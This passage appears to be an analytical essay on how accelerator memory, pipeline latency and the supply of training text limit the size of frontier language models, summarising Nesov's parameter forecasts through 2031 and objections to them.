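For GB200 racks, T is 24 milliseconds. Two racks take 36 milliseconds, which is just fast enough, and three would take 48.

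Two GB200 racks have 27.6 terabytes of memory. Half of that, 13.8 terabytes, can hold 27.6 trillion parameters at four bits each, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion. Two H100 servers have only 1.28 terabytes, so the same calculation gives about 1.3 trillion parameters.

| System | Year in wide use | Memory per system | Time to read it | Longest pipeline | Limit on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
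| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives memory sizes for two Blackwell racks: 13.4 terabytes for the GB200 and 20.7 for the GB300. Both read memory at 576 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 23 milliseconds on the GB200 and 36 on the GB300. The GB300's limit is lower because it has more memory but reads it no faster.

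### A plateau followed by a jump

Nesov compared these limits with the model size that would make the best use of each year's training compute. He assumed a sparsity of 8 through 2027 and 30 from 2028, when he expects memory to be plentiful.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters wanted | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
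| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,700–2,900 trillion |

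In 2023 the best model size for the available training compute was about equal to the largest size that memory allowed developers to serve at the target speed. In 2024 developers could have trained a model more than three times larger than that limit, so they had good reason to stay near one trillion parameters. GB200 racks then raised the limit about twentyfold. Developers could move straight to the size their training compute justified, which would look like a sudden jump after a flat period.

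GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, before these racks were widely available. Nesov thinks it may have had close to the 7.2 trillion parameters in the table. On the eight-GPU Blackwell servers that OpenAI might have had by then, a model that size would need a pipeline of five servers and could generate at most 44 tokens per second. This would help explain its high price, and perhaps also why OpenAI used a smaller model for its reasoning training.

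### How much depends on the assumptions

The twentyfold jump is the most reliable part of the calculation. A GB200 rack has nine times as many GPUs as an H100 server and 2.4 times as much memory per GPU, and Nesov allows two systems in both cases. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 4 halves the limits to 0.64 trillion and 14 trillion parameters, but the jump is still about twentyfold.

The height of the plateau is much less certain because it depends on the speed target. At 40 tokens per second instead of 80, a pass can take 75 milliseconds. Four H200 servers in a pipeline could then serve 4.5 trillion parameters, enough for the model that Nesov says developers would have wanted in 2024. GPT-4, at its leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the limit for 2023. Nesov replies that long reasoning, which makes speed more valuable, was not yet a concern.

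Drafting extra tokens matters just as much. Without it, a pass would have to finish in 12.5 milliseconds to reach 80 tokens per second. Even one H100 server takes 20 milliseconds to read its memory, so a provider could reach that speed only by leaving part of the memory unused.

Patel asked Pope whether model sizes had grown so little since GPT-4 because companies were waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope called larger racks "a huge unlock", but he attributed most of the benefit to faster reading, since a pipeline can already fit the parameters in memory. This is compatible with Nesov's limit, which depends on the time a pipeline takes, not on how many machines a company can buy. The two differ on how long a pipeline can practically be, and Pope considers four stages realistic. By Nesov's formula, four H100 servers could serve 2.6 trillion parameters, twice his limit for 2023, at up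 to 60 tokens per second.

Google's hardware offers a possible test of whether memory limited model size. Pope, who used to work on Google's chips, said the company had long connected large groups of them with fast links. If memory was the limit, Google could have served much larger models than its competitors in 2023 and 2024. Patel suggested that this might explain why Gemini had seemed to be ahead, but Pope thought sparsity, model design or training data could be just as important. Li estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro is somewhat larger than GPT-4.1, but the margins of error overlap almost completely.

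The memory limit is therefore a good explanation for why a company might have avoided models of several trillion parameters before 2025, especially for reasoning. It shows only that such models would have been slow or expensive, not that they were impossible.

### Objections to the forecast for 2028 and 2031

Readers of Nesov's forecast objected to the jump from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. Part of the jump comes from the change in sparsity. Active parameters, which matter more for cost, rise only sixfold. Nesov later lowered his estimate of the model's price from $165 to $70 per million output tokens, based on the cost of chip time and a gross margin of 70%.

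Nesov doesn't expect the 2028 model's ability to rise in proportion to its size. The model would have 24 times as many total parameters as the 2026 model but only 15 times the training compute. Greater sparsity would make that compute about twice as effective, but a shortage of text would cancel part of the gain. He guesses that the 2028 model would exceed Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 exceeds Claude Sonnet 4.5.

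One commenter asked whether providers could spread experts across several racks, as DeepSeek does with V3. Nesov agreed that this means his limits are not strict. He doubts that it would work well for the very largest models, because every layer would have to send data over the slow links between racks twice. Another commenter cited a report that the Rubin Ultra racks would be late. If they are, a 240-trillion-parameter model would not fit on the ordinary Rubin racks, whose limit is 83 trillion parameters.

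Others questioned the amount of training text. One recommended Farseer, StepFun's scaling law, in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the compute budget. Using it would make the models smaller. Nesov already assumes 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter, but he expects the ratio to stay fairly constant at a given sparsity.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 was a bigger problem for the forecast, since most of that year's Claude models took less than a tenth of the compute Nesov had assumed for the largest one. In his reply to backslashN, he cut his guess for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He had assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format, but now thinks it probably used a slower 16-bit one. He also now thinks 60 tokens per active parameter may be a better ratio than 120.

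With the lower compute, the same method gives a 2027 model of about 12 trillion total parameters at 120 tokens per active parameter, or 16 trillion at 60, instead of 30 trillion. Nesov's reply doesn't revise his forecasts for later years. If compute in 2028 is also a quarter of what he assumed, his method gives roughly 84 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion. That would still be much larger than any 2026 model, but the forecast depends heavily on training budgets, which companies seldom disclose.

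### The supply of training text

Text limits model size less directly. Stanford HAI cites projections by Epoch AI that, under certain assumptions, the largest training runs will start using all the available text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Some leading researchers say this has already happened for high-quality text, and call this situation "peak data".

Nesov assumes a supply of up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest material such as images and video. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion. The 200 trillion figure is a guess, and one commenter pointed out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much data they have, and that it could include a lot of code collected from users.

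The supply of training text also depends on how selective developers are. Patel and Han suggest that strict filtering may help small models more than large ones. A small model has little capacity, so its developer must choose text carefully, while a large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text. A developer who keeps only the best text may have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they did not test their view of large models.

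### Why scarce text can make models larger

A developer with plenty of text divides extra compute between parameters and tokens. When the text runs out, they can train on the same text again or build a larger model that learns more from each token. The model learns less from each repetition, so at some point extra parameters become the better use of compute.

Nesov's 2028 model shows how this works. With unlimited text, the best use of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at a sparsity of 30 would be 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens. Only 200 trillion tokens exist, a shortfall of about 4.5-fold. The developer has three options:

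| Option | Active parameters | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the text only | 3.7 trillion | 4.5 |
| Enlarge the model only | 16.7 trillion | 1 |
| Split the shortfall evenly | 7.9 trillion | 2.1 |

All three options take the same compute. Nesov chooses the even split, based on a loose reading of a 2026 study, and considers it plausible for up to four or five passes over the text. By 2031 the text shortfall is 15-fold, so the model would be almost four times as large as with unlimited text.

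Under this rule, once text is scarce and developers split the shortfall evenly, the best model size grows as the 0.75 power of compute instead of the square root. A hundredfold increase in compute then means about 32 times as many parameters instead of ten.

However, this assumes that developers want the best model for their training budget. A company that cares more about serving costs might spend less on pretraining. Patel and Han write that frontier models already train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla recommends. At that upper figure of 2,000 tokens per parameter, 200 trillion tokens are enough for only 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3 has. To use more compute without repeating text, the company would have to train a larger model, which would cost more to run.

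### Whether synthetic data can replace human text

If models could write good training text, the supply would grow with compute and the shortage might never arrive. Stanford HAI's 2026 report found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a lack of real data in pretraining. Earlier editions described research in which models got worse when synthetic text replaced real text in their training, and later research in which keeping some real text prevented this.

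Mixing real and synthetic data can make training five to ten times as fast at scale, according to Stanford HAI, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Mixing therefore saves compute but doesn't overcome the limit that real text places on model quality. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and for narrow tasks such as classification or writing code, but not for large general-purpose models. Synthetic data is more useful in post-training, where it improves reasoning and the handling of long texts.

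These findings come from published research, but the largest developers keep their methods secret. Patel and Han say the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely. They did not test whether synthetic data can expand a dataset without making the model worse. They think pretraining progress would stall if it can't, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

New human text is also harder to collect. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Some companies have turned to private sources. In May 2025, for example, Amazon signed an agreement with the New York Times to train AI models on its articles.

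### Which limit applies when

From 2023 to early 2025, limited memory discouraged companies without Google's chips from serving models much above one or two trillion parameters, while the shortage of training chips made the largest runs hard to justify. Both limits have eased. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size that 10²⁶ FLOP supports at a sparsity of 8, takes 1.5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. That is more than twice the memory that Nesov's method allots to parameters on two H100 servers, but about a ninth of the memory of one GB200 rack. Moonshot's advice to run Kimi K3 on at least 64 connected chips is consistent with this account, since a GB200 rack has 72 chips and an H100 server has eight.

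Nesov originally expected text to run short in 2027, when the model he projected would have needed 350 trillion tokens. With his lower compute figure, it would need only 120 to 170 trillion, so the shortage would come later. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 45 trillion tokens at 120 per active parameter. Using 200 trillion at the same ratio would take 20 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year from that level, developers will reach 200 trillion tokens in 2028. If it grows 70% a year, roughly the pace from GPT-4 to most of the 2026 Claude models, they will reach it in about 2032.
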